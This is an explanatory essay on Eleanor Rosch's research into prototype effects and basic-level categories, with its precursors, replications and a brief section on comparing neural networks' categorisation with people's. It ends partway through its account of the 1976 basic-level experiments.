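# Basic-level categories and prototype effects: what Rosch found, and whether machines categorise the same way

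## Categories before Rosch: definitions, names and folk taxonomies

A category is a set of things, such as trucks, weddings or trout, that people treat as equivalent for some purpose, usually under one name. Psychologists call a person's mental representation of a category a concept. They study concepts because people rely on them whenever they meet something new. In an example from Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, someone who walks into an unfamiliar classroom knows at once what the chairs are for, despite never having seen them before.

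Any one object belongs to many categories. The chair at a kitchen table is a kitchen chair, a chair, a piece of furniture and an artefact. If it is in the way, people say "move that chair", and hardly anyone calls it furniture or a kitchen chair. People also judge a chair to be a better example of furniture than a rug. The first fact concerns the level at which people name an object, and the second concerns how well the object represents a category that contains it. The American psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured both in the 1970s and placed them in a single scheme in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), which gave category systems a vertical and a horizontal dimension. The vertical dimension is inclusiveness, which increases from collie through dog, mammal and animal to living thing. The horizontal dimension runs across categories of similar inclusiveness, such as dog, cat, car, bus,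 chair and sofa. Good and bad examples belong to the horizontal dimension because, in Rosch's account, people keep neighbouring categories apart by thinking of each one through its clearest cases.

An attribute is any property that people ascribe to a thing, such as having legs or being something to sit on. A taxonomy is a set of categories ordered by inclusion. Each category lies wholly inside the one above it and does not fill it: all chairs are furniture, but so are tables and lamps. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, worked with nine taxonomies, including this one:

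| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Superordinate | Furniture |
| Basic | Chair, lamp, table |
| Subordinate | Living-room chair, kitchen chair, desk lamp, floor lamp, dining-room table, kitchen table |

The basic level is the one people prefer for naming and recognising things. Levels above it are called superordinate and those below it subordinate, so a taxonomy with six or seven layers can have several of each.

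### The classical view

The theory of categories that psychologists inherited gave them no reason to expect either fact about the chair. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace that theory to Aristotle and, within experimental psychology, to a 1920 monograph by Clark Hull. In their reconstruction, a person represents a category by a single summary description that applies to every member. The features in the description are individually necessary (every member has them) and jointly sufficient (anything that has them all is a member). For a category C with defining features F₁ to Fₙ:

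x belongs to C if and only if F₁(x) and F₂(x) and … and Fₙ(x).

A square is a closed figure with four sides, equal sides and equal angles. Smith and Medin add an assumption about taxonomies: the definition of a category contains the definitions of the categories above it. The definition of "quadrilateral" has only the first two features of "square", so every square is a quadrilateral. A necessary feature must be part of what makes something a member of the category, not just a feature that all members share. Even if no bachelor in the world wore a wedding ring, not wearing one would not be part of what makes a man a bachelor.

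Much of the theory's appeal lay in how much a single definition could explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it accounts for how people learn a concept (they assemble its features), how they categorise (they check the features one by one) and what the word refers to (whatever passes the check). But an object can only pass or fail this check. If a chair and a rug both pass the test for furniture, the definition gives no reason to call the chair a better example. It also gives no reason to prefer one name over another, since a kitchen chair satisfies the definitions of "kitchen chair", "chair" and "furniture" equally well.

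Psychologists studied definitions with specially made materials. In *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, Epstein (1982) describes the wooden blocks used by Lev Vygotsky and his colleagues. The blocks varied in colour, shape, size and height, and each had a nonsense syllable on its underside. The experimenter picked out a tall, large block labelled "lag" and asked for others of the same kind, then turned over the wrong choices until the person could sort every block by height and size.

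Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin ran the most influential experiments of this type for their 1956 book *A Study of Thinking*. Hampton (2024) summarises the task in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*. Students saw a nine-by-nine array of 81 figures, which showed each combination of four dimensions with three values once. The experimenter pointed out one member of a class and told the students what type of rule to look for, and they chose further figures to ask about. Suppose the rule is "red and square". A cautious student changes one dimension at a time, and learns that colour matters if an otherwise identical green figure falls outside the class. Four such questions settle any conjunctive ("this and that") rule. A bolder student changes two dimensions at once. A "yes" then rules out both, but a "no" doesn't show which of them mattered. Conjunctive rules tended to be the easiest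 to discover.

These experiments show that people can find a definition when an experimenter has built one into a category, but they are weak evidence that an everyday category such as "chair" has one. Each combination of features also occurs only once in the array, so a figure's colour carries no information about its shape. Rosch later emphasised that features in the world tend to occur together, so that an animal's feathers are a good guide to whether it has wings. Bruner and his co-authors knew that everyday cues can be uncertain and gave a chapter to categorising with probabilistic cues, but most of their work used categories with strict rules.

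### Wittgenstein on games

Philosophers already had a well-known argument that ordinary words do not work like this. In sections 65 to 69 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common, and told his readers to look at the cases before assuming that there must be something. Patience involves no competition between players, because one person plays it alone. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other features of games. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because build, eye colour and gait recur in different combinations among relatives. He also compared the similarities to the fibres of a thread, which make it strong by overlapping, though no single fibre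 runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein anticipated the objection that all games do share a property, that of having at least one feature from a list. He replied that this is playing with words, like saying that one thing runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. He also denied that a word needs a boundary before people can use it. People can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, just as they can define a pace as 75 centimetres, but they could already measure in paces without that definition.

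Wittgenstein's argument leaves the classical view's definitions possible but removes the grounds for presuming they exist. Smith and Medin restate it as the inference that many concepts have no defining features, since decades of analysis have not found any. One good definition of "game" would overturn that conclusion for that word. A defender can also argue that people have searched among the visible features that help them identify things quickly, when the definition lies in something more abstract, such as function. Still, attempts at definition have a poor record. The definition of "dog" tried in Noba's chapter, "a four-legged animal that barks", fails because some dogs lose a leg or their bark and remain dogs. The features that all dogs do share, such as having blood and breathing, also apply to people. Hampton doubts that Wittgenstein meant his argument as a theory of concepts in general.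 It also included no method for measuring resemblance, and Rosch and Carolyn Mervis supplied one in 1975.

### Brown's question about names

Two years after Bruner's book, Roger Brown, a psychologist who had written its appendix on language, took up the vertical question of how general a name to use. *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (Brown, 1958) begins with a dime, which can also correctly be called money, a metal object, a thing or a 1952 dime. Yet adults who name things for children make very uniform choices. They say "dime" or "money", and they call the dog on the lawn "dog" or "Prince", less often "boxer" and almost never "quadruped". Brown had no counts, so he tested explanations against what he had heard parents say.

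Short words are usually also common, and a preference for them would explain why adults say "dog" rather than "quadruped". It would not explain why they call a pineapple "pineapple", since "fruit" is both shorter and more frequent in print. Frequency could still explain that choice if one counted only the occasions on which people name pineapples, but no such counts existed, and Brown admitted that he was explaining imagined preferences by imagined frequencies. Even with real counts, one would still have to explain why people use one name more often than another.

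Brown argued that the most common name for a thing categorises it at "the level of usual utility". People name coins by denomination because all dimes buy the same amount, which differs from what a nickel buys, and most people have no need to tell individual dimes apart. A family calls its dog Prince because it treats him as unique, but the neighbours call him a dog. A new chair that the children may not sit on becomes "the good chair". The preferred level can therefore differ between groups. It can also change with age, since "money" is specific enough for a small child who only needs to learn not to put coins in the mouth. This also means that vocabulary need not grow only from specific to general or only the other way. Children usually learn "fish" before the more specific "perch" and the more general "vertebrate".

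The weak point is that Brown had no general measure of utility. He could point to prices for coins, but for pineapples he could say only that all fruits are equivalent for few purposes. That is plausible, but it would not let anyone predict the preferred level in an unfamiliar taxonomy. In a footnote, he also took a position that Rosch would later oppose. Dimes resemble each other more than they resemble nickels because a mint made them that way. Brown thought that perception does not force a child to classify dogs, flowers and insects in any particular way, and that the child's main clue must be the names adults use.

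### Berlin and the folk genus

Some anthropologists went further. Edmund Leach, whom Rosch and her colleagues quote, wrote in 1964 that a young child perceives the environment as a continuum and learns from others to divide it into separate, named things. If so, there is little reason to expect two peoples to classify the plants around them in the same way.

Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* describes how the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared the plant names of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, with scientific species, and reached opposite conclusions in 1966 and 1973. In 1966 their unit was the smallest named category, one with no further named divisions. In a sample of 200, 34% matched one scientific species, 41% lumped several species together and 25% split a species up, so they concluded that the two systems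 did not correspond in any predictable way. In 1973 they reanalysed essentially the same data using a different unit. They sorted folk categories into ranks, chiefly life-forms (tree, vine), generics (oak, pine) and specifics (white pine). They used the form of the name as evidence of rank, since a generic typically has a simple name and a specific adds a qualifier to it. For example, the first method counted sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn as separate units dividing a single species, *Zea mays*, while the second used corn as the unit, which matches the species exactly. With the new method, folk classification agreed much better with scientific classification, and the folk systems of different peoples agreed much better with each other.

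Berlin concluded that folk classification centres on the genus, the level of oak and maple. Categories at this level, called generics, are the most numerous in a folk taxonomy and the first that children learn, and Berlin argued in 1972 that a language's earliest plant names refer to them. In Berlin's account, unlike Brown's, the organisms themselves help determine the preferred level, because oaks differ from maples in many correlated ways.

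The naming rule has exceptions. "Dog" divides into hound, setter and terrier, which divide again into kinds such as basset hound and Irish setter, so by the rule "dog" should rank with "tree". People's categories can also fail to nest neatly. A scrub oak is an oak and an oak is a tree, yet a scrub oak is a shrub. Boster also cites a finding that American college students know "maple", "oak" and "elm" as names of trees but very often cannot identify one. Rosch and her colleagues objected that Berlin's evidence covered only living things and listed few attributes, and that he located the level by linguistic criteria. In their 1976 experiments, they looked for it by psychological criteria, in furniture and vehicles as well as trees.

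### Putting the same questions to a neural network

Researchers now study both dimensions in artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers adjusted during training. An image classifier gives a picture a score for each label on a fixed list. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, piece by piece, which lets it answer questions. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes its usual parts as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. Some papers, including *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024), also count CLIP as a vision-language model, although CLIP writes no text. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents a word or an image, and training tends to give similar things similar lists. CLIP's training draws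 the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

One way to test a network is by its answers. An experimenter can show it a photograph of a kitchen chair and record whether it answers "chair", or ask it to rate a rug as an example of furniture, and then compare the results with people's. The other way is to read out its embeddings and measure how close they lie. A common measure for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

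cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does, the embeddings contain something like a difference in typicality.

Researchers often choose between comparing internal representations and comparing answers based on what they can access. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) leaves out proprietary models because outsiders cannot extract their internal representations. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts, compares answers because emotion processing in the human brain is too widely distributed to yield a representation equivalent to a model's. Across scenarios covering 15 emotions, the language models' answers varied less within each emotion than people's did and differed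 more between emotions, so answers alone can reveal a difference in how categories are structured.

Internal measurements can reveal things that a correct label does not show. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that familiar classes formed coherent, well-separated groups inside image classifiers, while unfamiliar material such as microscope images formed less coherent groups. Inside language models, hateful and non-hateful speech had nearly the same average representation, so a classifier built on top might have to learn the boundary between them. However, a neat cluster of chairs among the embeddings does not prove that the network uses that cluster when it names a chair.

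## 1971 to 1975: typical members and family resemblance

Rosch began with colour, publishing her first papers on it in 1971 and 1972 under the name Eleanor Heider. Her best-known participants were the Dani, a farming people in the highlands of western New Guinea. The Dani language has two basic colour terms, *mili* for dark and cool colours and *mola* for light and warm ones. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had argued that the boundaries between colours differ across languages, but that speakers everywhere choose much the same best examples, which they called focal colours. If this agreement comes from vision rather than vocabulary, the Dani should find a focal red easier to remember than a purplish red, even though they have no separate word for either.

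Rosch reported in 1972 that the Dani, like Americans, recognised focal colours more accurately than others. Participants looked at a colour chip and, after a delay, tried to pick it out of a large array. The Dani also learned new names for focal colours with fewer errors. For a study published in 1973, she taught categories of colours and shapes to 162 Dani. Some colour categories had a focal colour in the middle with variants around it, and others had the focal colour at the edge. The Dani learned a category more easily when the focal colour was in the middle. Even when the focal colour was at the edge, they tended to learn it faster than the other members and to choose it as the most typical.

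Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff tried to replicate the 1972 work with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms, and published the results in 2000. After the researchers corrected for a bias towards choosing focal chips, the Berinmo recognised focal colours no better than others. The Berinmo also learned names for focal colours no faster. Speakers discriminated colours more sharply only across boundaries that their own language marks. The experiments did not test the same people or repeat the 1973 category-learning task, but the result removes much of the support for the idea that vision alone determines the best examples of colours.

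Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, suggested that colours, simple shapes and facial expressions may have members that stand out before anyone forms a category around them. They thought that in most other domains, such as furniture, people must work out the best examples from the members they meet.

### Rating and verifying typical members

*Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) summarises a second study from 1973, on everyday nouns. Participants rated how well six items from each of eight categories fitted their idea or image of the category name. The ratings predicted how quickly people could verify sentences of the form "A (member) is a (category)", with faster "true" answers for typical members. The gap in response time between good and poor members was much larger for ten-year-olds than for adults, which Rosch took as a sign that children learn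 the category membership of typical items first. However, children are slower at most timed tasks, and general slowness would also widen the gap. Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith, also in 1973, confirmed the link between typicality and speed using 12 members from each of three categories.

Rosch had chosen the six items in each category to cover a wide range, which makes agreement more likely. The 1975 study used 50 to 60 members in each of ten categories: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. In the instructions, Rosch asked students to imagine a true red and then an orangish one, and told them that a retriever is a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese, regardless of which they would rather own. The students then rated every member from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Rosch analysed the forms of 209 native English speakers.

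Chair ranked first among items of furniture, followed by sofa and table. Lamp and piano ranked lower, then rug, with vase and telephone near the bottom. Among fruits, orange, apple and banana ranked highest, while coconut, tomato and olive ranked last in the sample of 20 that Rosch and Mervis later used. When Rosch split the raters into random halves, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 or more in every category. Average ratings by students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or more. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of raters gave the top item a rating of 1.

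Correlations between averages can hide disagreement between individuals. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, report a 2006 paper by Wenchi Yeh and Lawrence Barsalou in which the typicality judgements of different people correlated at only 0.45. One person's judgements two weeks apart correlated at 0.81. Specifying a situation raised the agreement between people to 0.70. These figures are compatible with Rosch's. If the ratings of single people correlate at r on average, the averages of two groups of k people should correlate at

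k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.45 and k = 104, about half of Rosch's sample, this gives 0.99. Even an r of 0.25 would give 0.97. Rosch therefore showed that American students as a group have a very stable order, but any two of them may disagree about much of it, especially below the top few items.

The scale also combined two questions, because a student who rated a telephone 7 as furniture may have meant that it was a very poor example or that it was not furniture at all. In *Natural Categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two separate sessions whether 540 items belonged to given categories. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. Rosch was aware of the difficulty and ran one of her 1975 experiments to check that her timing results did not arise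 simply because people excluded the poor examples from the category.

Those timing results came from priming, in which an experimenter gives people information in advance and measures whether it speeds up their response. Participants received a category name such as "furniture" and, two seconds later, saw a pair of words or pictures. They judged as fast as they could whether the two items belonged to the same category. The name helped or hindered them depending on how typical the items were. For identical pairs, it had this effect only if it came before the pair, not together with it. Rosch inferred that the name had already brought to mind something closer to the good examples than to the poor ones.

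The word "red" seems to prepare people to see a good example of red, while "furniture" seems to prepare them in a less visual way. Giving people a colour's name in advance helped them match good examples and slowed them on poor ones, even when they only had to judge whether two patches were physically identical. With furniture and the other object categories, the effect disappeared under that instruction.

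Similarity between category members may explain the effect without a special role for prototypes. In *Priming in Semantic Categories*, Evans (1979) used category members as primes and varied their similarity to the pair that followed. Participants responded "same" faster after a similar prime than after a dissimilar one, even when Evans controlled for whether prime and pair matched in typicality. On this account, typical members have an advantage because of their position in a wider pattern of similarities.

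### Counting shared attributes

The ratings show that people find some members more typical than others, but they don't explain why. Rosch and Mervis proposed that typical members share many attributes with the rest of their category and few with other categories. They borrowed Wittgenstein's term "family resemblance" for this property and measured it numerically.

Rosch and Mervis used six of the ten categories and chose 20 members of each, ranging from the best examples to the worst. Each of 400 students saw six names, one from each category, and had 90 seconds per name to write down attributes, which gave 20 lists for every item. Two judges then struck out attributes that were plainly false. They also credited members with attributes that students had listed only for other members of the category, if both judges were certain that the attribute was obviously true. They could not add attributes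 of their own.

Every attribute then received a weight equal to the number of members that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. If A(i) is the set of attributes of item i, and n(a) is the number of members with attribute a, then

FR(i) = Σ n(a), summed over every a in A(i).

Here is a small invented example with four members of furniture, each with four attributes. The number after each attribute is its weight.

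| Item | Attributes and weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | rests on the floor (3), has legs (2), made of wood (2), has a back (1) | 8 |
| Table | rests on the floor (3), has legs (2), made of wood (2), people eat at it (1) | 8 |
| Rug | rests on the floor (3), woven (1), people walk on it (1), rolls up (1) | 6 |
| Telephone | rings (1), people talk into it (1), has buttons (1), made of plastic (1) | 4 |

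The telephone has as many attributes as the chair, but shares none of them with the other three items. In the real data, too, students listed about as many attributes for atypical members as for typical ones, but the atypical members shared fewer of theirs with other members. Simply adding up the weights assumes that an attribute's going from one member to two adds as much resemblance as its going from 18 to 19. Rosch and Mervis therefore also computed a version using the natural logarithm of each weight. In the example, this gives the chair and the table 2.48 each, the rug 1.10 and the telephone 0.

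Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 members of each category by family resemblance score and by typicality, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. They also counted the attributes shared by all five of the most typical members, and those shared by all five of the least typical.

| Category | Correlation with typicality | Correlation, logarithmic score | Attributes shared by the five most typical | Attributes shared by the five least typical |
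|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 0.84 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 0.88 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 0.93 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 0.88 | 21 | 0 |

Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category. Four categories had one such attribute and two had none. In three of those four, the attribute also applied to many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of other foods. Yet people who heard about the experiment usually insisted that the members must have plenty in common, even when they could not name an attribute without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis's explanation was that people who hear "vehicle" think of cars and trucks, which do have a lot in common, and assume that the rest of the category is like them.

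The same structure appeared when people judged overall similarity without listing anything. For five of the categories, fifteen people per category rated how similar every pair of items was. A scaling program then placed similar items close together in a space. The higher an item's family-resemblance score, the closer it lay to the centre, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on asking people for lists.

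Rosch and Mervis presented their work as empirical confirmation of Wittgenstein's argument that a category does not need formal criteria. This claim goes a little beyond their data, since they concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization* adds that Wittgenstein never held that sharing enough features with other games makes something a game. The experiment does show that the attributes people readily think of can order a category's members by typicality without defining the category.

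Rosch later observed that people need to know the category already to recognise some of these attributes. They call a piano large because they compare it with other furniture, though it is small next to a building, and "seat" means little to someone who does not know what a chair is. A culture may also describe attributes in ways that make its categories look more distinct. The scores could therefore reflect existing categories as well as help explain them.

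Another simplification is that an attribute's weight depends only on how many members have it. In the doctoral dissertation *Prototype Frames* (2022), Schuster notes that flying adds more to a bird's typicality than being small does. Schuster's alternative uses people's estimates of how likely a member of the category is to have an attribute and how likely a thing with that attribute is to belong to the category. Its predictions correlated with rated typicality about as well as the older family-resemblance score did.

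### Neighbouring categories

Rosch and Mervis also predicted that typical members would have little in common with other categories. To test this, they needed to know which categories compete with furniture or fruit. But people gave no consistent answers when asked what an item might be if it were not, say, furniture, so they used an indirect measure. Another 400 students wrote down three categories for each item. A category earned three points if listed first, two if second and one if third. An item's dominance score was the expected category's lead over its most frequent rival plus its lead over the second most frequent. A chair would score highly if most people wrote "furniture" first and their other answers varied.

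Typicality correlated with dominance in all five categories tested, at 0.83 for furniture, 0.82 for vehicle, 0.77 for weapon, 0.71 for fruit and 0.67 for vegetable. The experimenters had left out clothing by mistake.

Rosch and Mervis could run a more direct test with basic-level categories, because people could say what a chair is easily mistaken for. They collected 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, ranging from the best example to the worst that was still clearly a member. Thirty-two people rated the pictures for typicality, and others listed their attributes. Family resemblance correlated with typicality at 0.81 for chairs and 0.94 for cars, with lamps lowest at 0.69. So prototype effects also occur within basic-level categories, even though their members share many attributes. Rosch and Mervis then counted how many attributes each chair shared with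 pictures of sofas, stools and cushions, and each car with trucks, buses and motorcycles. Pictures with more overlap were rated less typical, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

### Categories made of letters

All these results are correlations. People have known chairs since childhood, and what makes chairs typical could be something else that goes along with shared attributes. To find out whether family resemblance can cause prototype effects, Rosch and Mervis made up categories in which they controlled it. Each category consisted of six strings of five letters or digits, and students learned to sort the strings of two categories by pressing one of two keys. One category was built like this, though the students saw the letters of each string in scrambled order:

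| String | Family-resemblance score | Letters shared with an overlapping second category |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 15 | 0 |
| XPHMQ | 19 | 1 |
| PHMQB | 21 | 2 |
| HMQBL | 21 | 3 |
| MQBLF | 19 | 4 |
| QBLFS | 15 | 5 |

No letter occurs in all six strings, and the middle strings share the most letters with the others. In the first of the two experiments, the second category shared no letters with this one, so only family resemblance varied. Students made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings while learning and 5.5 on the two outer ones. After practice they identified the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the outer ones in 692, and they ranked the middle ones as more typical. A different structure, in which family resemblance fell steadily from the first string to the last, produced the same effects. A control category, where every string had the same family resemblance score,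 showed no significant differences.

Next, Rosch and Mervis paired the categories with others that shared some of their letters. Differences now appeared even in the control category, where students made 7.1 errors on the least overlapping strings and took 909 milliseconds to identify them, compared with 12.6 errors and 1,125 milliseconds for the most overlapping ones. Overlap alone can therefore create prototype effects. In the category shown above, the first three strings now had a clear advantage over the last three, although both halves have the same family-resemblance scores. Within the first three, strings with more family resemblance also overlapped more, so the two influences worked against each other. Errors and typicality rankings no longer differed significantly among these strings, and students responded faster to those with less overlap.

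This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the students had no prior preferences among the strings. But it comes from only ten students per condition, and it does not separate family resemblance from frequency, because students saw the letters of the middle strings more often. Rosch and Mervis acknowledged this, and pointed out that the frequency of natural category members did not correlate with their typicality. The experiments also do not show what the students had learned. They may have formed a summary of the category, counted letters or remembered the individual strings, as later exemplar models proposed.

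### What the effects imply about the mind

By 1978 Rosch could list prototype effects in most of the measures psychologists used. People asked to name members of a category tend to name typical ones earlier. Typicality also affects which sentences sound right. It sounds natural to call a penguin "technically a bird", but odd to say the same of a robin. In a sentence about twenty or so birds that perch on telephone wires and twitter in the morning, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence absurd.

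The experiments measured degrees of typicality. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch rejected the inference that people carry a prototype of each category in their heads and compare new things with it. She called talk of "the prototype" of a natural category a "convenient grammatical fiction". Only some artificial categories have a single prototype, because an experimenter has defined one.

The effects rule out any model of sentence verification that predicts people will take equally long to confirm that robins and penguins are birds, and any model in which people search through a category completely at random. Rosch also thought that definitions alone could probably not account for all the known facts. But many kinds of theory remain possible. A prototype could take the form of a list of features, a structural description or an image-like template, and people could match things to it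 in different ways. They could learn what is typical by counting attributes, by storing examples or by hearing an adult say, "Now that's a real coat."

This position was more cautious than some of Rosch's earlier wording. In 1975 she had written that people appear to represent colour categories in terms of a prototype surrounded by less similar colours, and she had designed the priming experiments to study what mental representations contain. But even then she said that she was not building a model of memory. The disclaimer makes her position easier to defend, because any theory that reproduces the effects is compatible with it. For the same reason, the effects cannot be used to choose between those theories without further assumptions.

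### Repeating the ratings

The closest repeat of Rosch's rating study, Uyeda and Mandler's *Prototypicality Norms for 28 Semantic Categories* (1980), used all ten of her categories and added 18 more, with 30 members in each. Fifty students in San Diego rated the members of each category on the same seven-point scale. The instructions were similar to Rosch's but added that a good example is one you would point out to a child learning what a dog is. The table lists each item's average rating from the 1980 study, where 1 is best, beside its rank among the 20 items that Rosch and Mervis took from the original norms.

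| Furniture | Place in 1975 | Mean in 1980 | Fruit | Place in 1975 | Mean in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1.24 | Orange | 1 | 1.14 |
| Table | 3 | 1.26 | Apple | 2 | 1.18 |
| Lamp | 9 | 2.98 | Pineapple | 11 | 2.60 |
| Piano | 10 | 3.98 | Watermelon | 14 | 3.12 |
| Rug | 13 | 4.60 | Pomegranate | 16 | 4.72 |
| Radio | 14 | 5.30 | Coconut | 18 | 4.78 |
| Picture | 17 | 5.32 | Tomato | 19 | 5.28 |

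The average ratings correlated with Rosch's at 0.94 for clothing, 0.93 for fruit and 0.92 for furniture, and at between 0.83 and 0.89 for toys, sports and tools. The correlation for birds was only 0.71, possibly because the San Diego list contained no penguin or ostrich, and the averages for birds ranged only from 2.04 for a dove to 4.74 for a vulture. Small disagreements lower a correlation more when the items differ less. Researchers later used norms like these as a human standard for testing language models.

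Four decades later, Banks and Connell (2022) published British ratings in *Category Production Norms for 117 Concrete and Abstract Categories*. Their 127 participants, all native speakers, rated over 2,200 members of concrete and abstract categories on a five-point scale, and again agreed well with each other (reliability between 0.79 and 0.90). However, these data are compromised as a test of whether typicality has stayed the same since the 1970s, because Banks and Connell used older norms, including Rosch's, to screen out careless participants. They compared everyone's answers on a few items with those norms and excluded 14 people whose answers hardly varied and correlated poorly with them. This is a sensible check on attention, but it builds some agreement with the older norms into the new ratings.

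Banks and Connell's other data show more clearly which categories change. They asked sixty participants to name as many members of a category as they could in a minute, and compared the answers with earlier lists from Britain and the United States. Answers for colours and units of time were very similar in the two countries, while those for trees, vehicles and weather differed a great deal. Within Britain, answers for fruit, insects, flowers and vegetables had stayed fairly consistent since the early 1980s, but those for weapons, fish, birds and sports had changed more. Trout and plaice, which more than half of the earlier participants named as fish, had fallen to 15%, and tuna had risen from 19% to 60%. In American lists, the answers for colours barely changed between 1969 and 2004, but the most frequent dances went from the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot to ballet, tango, salsa and hip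 hop.

Members that people name more often tend to be rated as more typical, but the correlation in Banks and Connell's data was a moderate 0.55. A fish can become more familiar from the supermarket without becoming a much better example of a fish. Some of the apparent drift may also be noise, because only 20 people named members of each category in the new British study, compared with 72 in the one from the 1980s.

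The evidence on age that Rosch cited in 1978 covered learning and speed, not changes in ratings over a lifetime. She relied on her own results with ten-year-olds and on Jeremy Anglin's finding that young children learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do.

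## 1976: twelve experiments on the basic level

Typicality ratings compare members of a single category, so they do not explain why people say "chair" when two other names are also correct. Brown had asked the same question about the dime. Rosch and Mervis studied it with three colleagues at Berkeley, Wayne Gray, David Johnson and Penny Boyes-Braem, in the twelve experiments of *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*.

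They started from the objects rather than the names. Unlike the figures in Bruner's arrays, real objects have attributes that tend to occur together. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway point out that a thing with a beak will probably also have wings, fly, eat worms and build nests. If attributes cluster like this, some ways of categorising objects are more informative than others.

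Rosch and colleagues argued that categories have to meet two conflicting needs. Narrow categories let people predict a lot about an object from its name. But people also need to ignore differences that don't matter, such as, usually, whether a chair belongs in the kitchen or the living room. The best compromise should be the most general category whose members still have many attributes in common. Moving up from chair to furniture loses most of those attributes. Moving down to kitchen chair adds few, so kitchen chairs share nearly all their attributes with other chairs. Rosch and colleagues also expressed the idea in terms of cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given one of its attributes. Corter and Gluck (1992) called research on the basic level the clearest evidence that some natural categories are better than others.

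### Ninety names

Rosch and colleagues chose their categories by rule, because hand-picked examples could have made almost any level look special. A superordinate category qualified if at least four of its members were common words in a large sample of written English. They excluded parts of the body and of buildings because these are parts, not kinds. They also excluded "animal", because people often use it to mean mammal, and "food", because it cuts across other taxonomies. The only living things that passed were birds, but Berlin's predictions were about living things, so the researchers relaxed the rule to admit trees, fish and snakes.

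Five judges then wrote down the superordinate and the subordinates of every common member of the 13 categories that remained. A taxonomy qualified only if it had at least three members for which all five judges gave the same single superordinate and agreed on at least two subordinates. Vegetables, toys, weapons and snakes did not qualify. Each of the other nine taxonomies supplied one superordinate name, three names from the level below and six subordinate names, 90 names in all.

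Requiring the judges to agree favours categories that nest neatly. A knife, which could be a tool or a weapon, would probably have failed. The rule also did not determine which level would be basic. Rosch later wrote that for categories such as furniture and tools, the middle level matched the experimenters' intuition. For trees, fish and birds, they followed Berlin and put oak, trout and sparrow in the middle.

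### Attributes, movements and outlines

The first experiment measured the bundles of attributes directly. Two hundred students each listed the attributes of nine things, all named at the same level, so nobody had to compare a chair with a kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted as shared if at least six of them listed it.

In the second experiment, another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. Two students' descriptions matched only if they mentioned the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the same activity. For example, bending the knees after turning one's back to a chair and before putting one's weight on it counted as a different movement from bending them later to put one's feet on a desk. A movement counted as shared if at least four of the 20 students described it. The table gives the results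 for the six taxonomies that were not biological by Berlin's criteria, which put fruit with the artefacts. The basic and subordinate figures are averages over the names at each level.

| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | Attributes: basic | Attributes: subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Movements: basic | Movements: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
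| Fruit | 7 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Both measures rise steeply from the superordinate to the basic level and then flatten out. The only action that enough students reported for furniture in general was running their eyes over it. For a chair they agreed on a sequence of movements that ended with letting go of their weight, straightening the back and leaning back. For a living-room chair they added little except that the body sinks.

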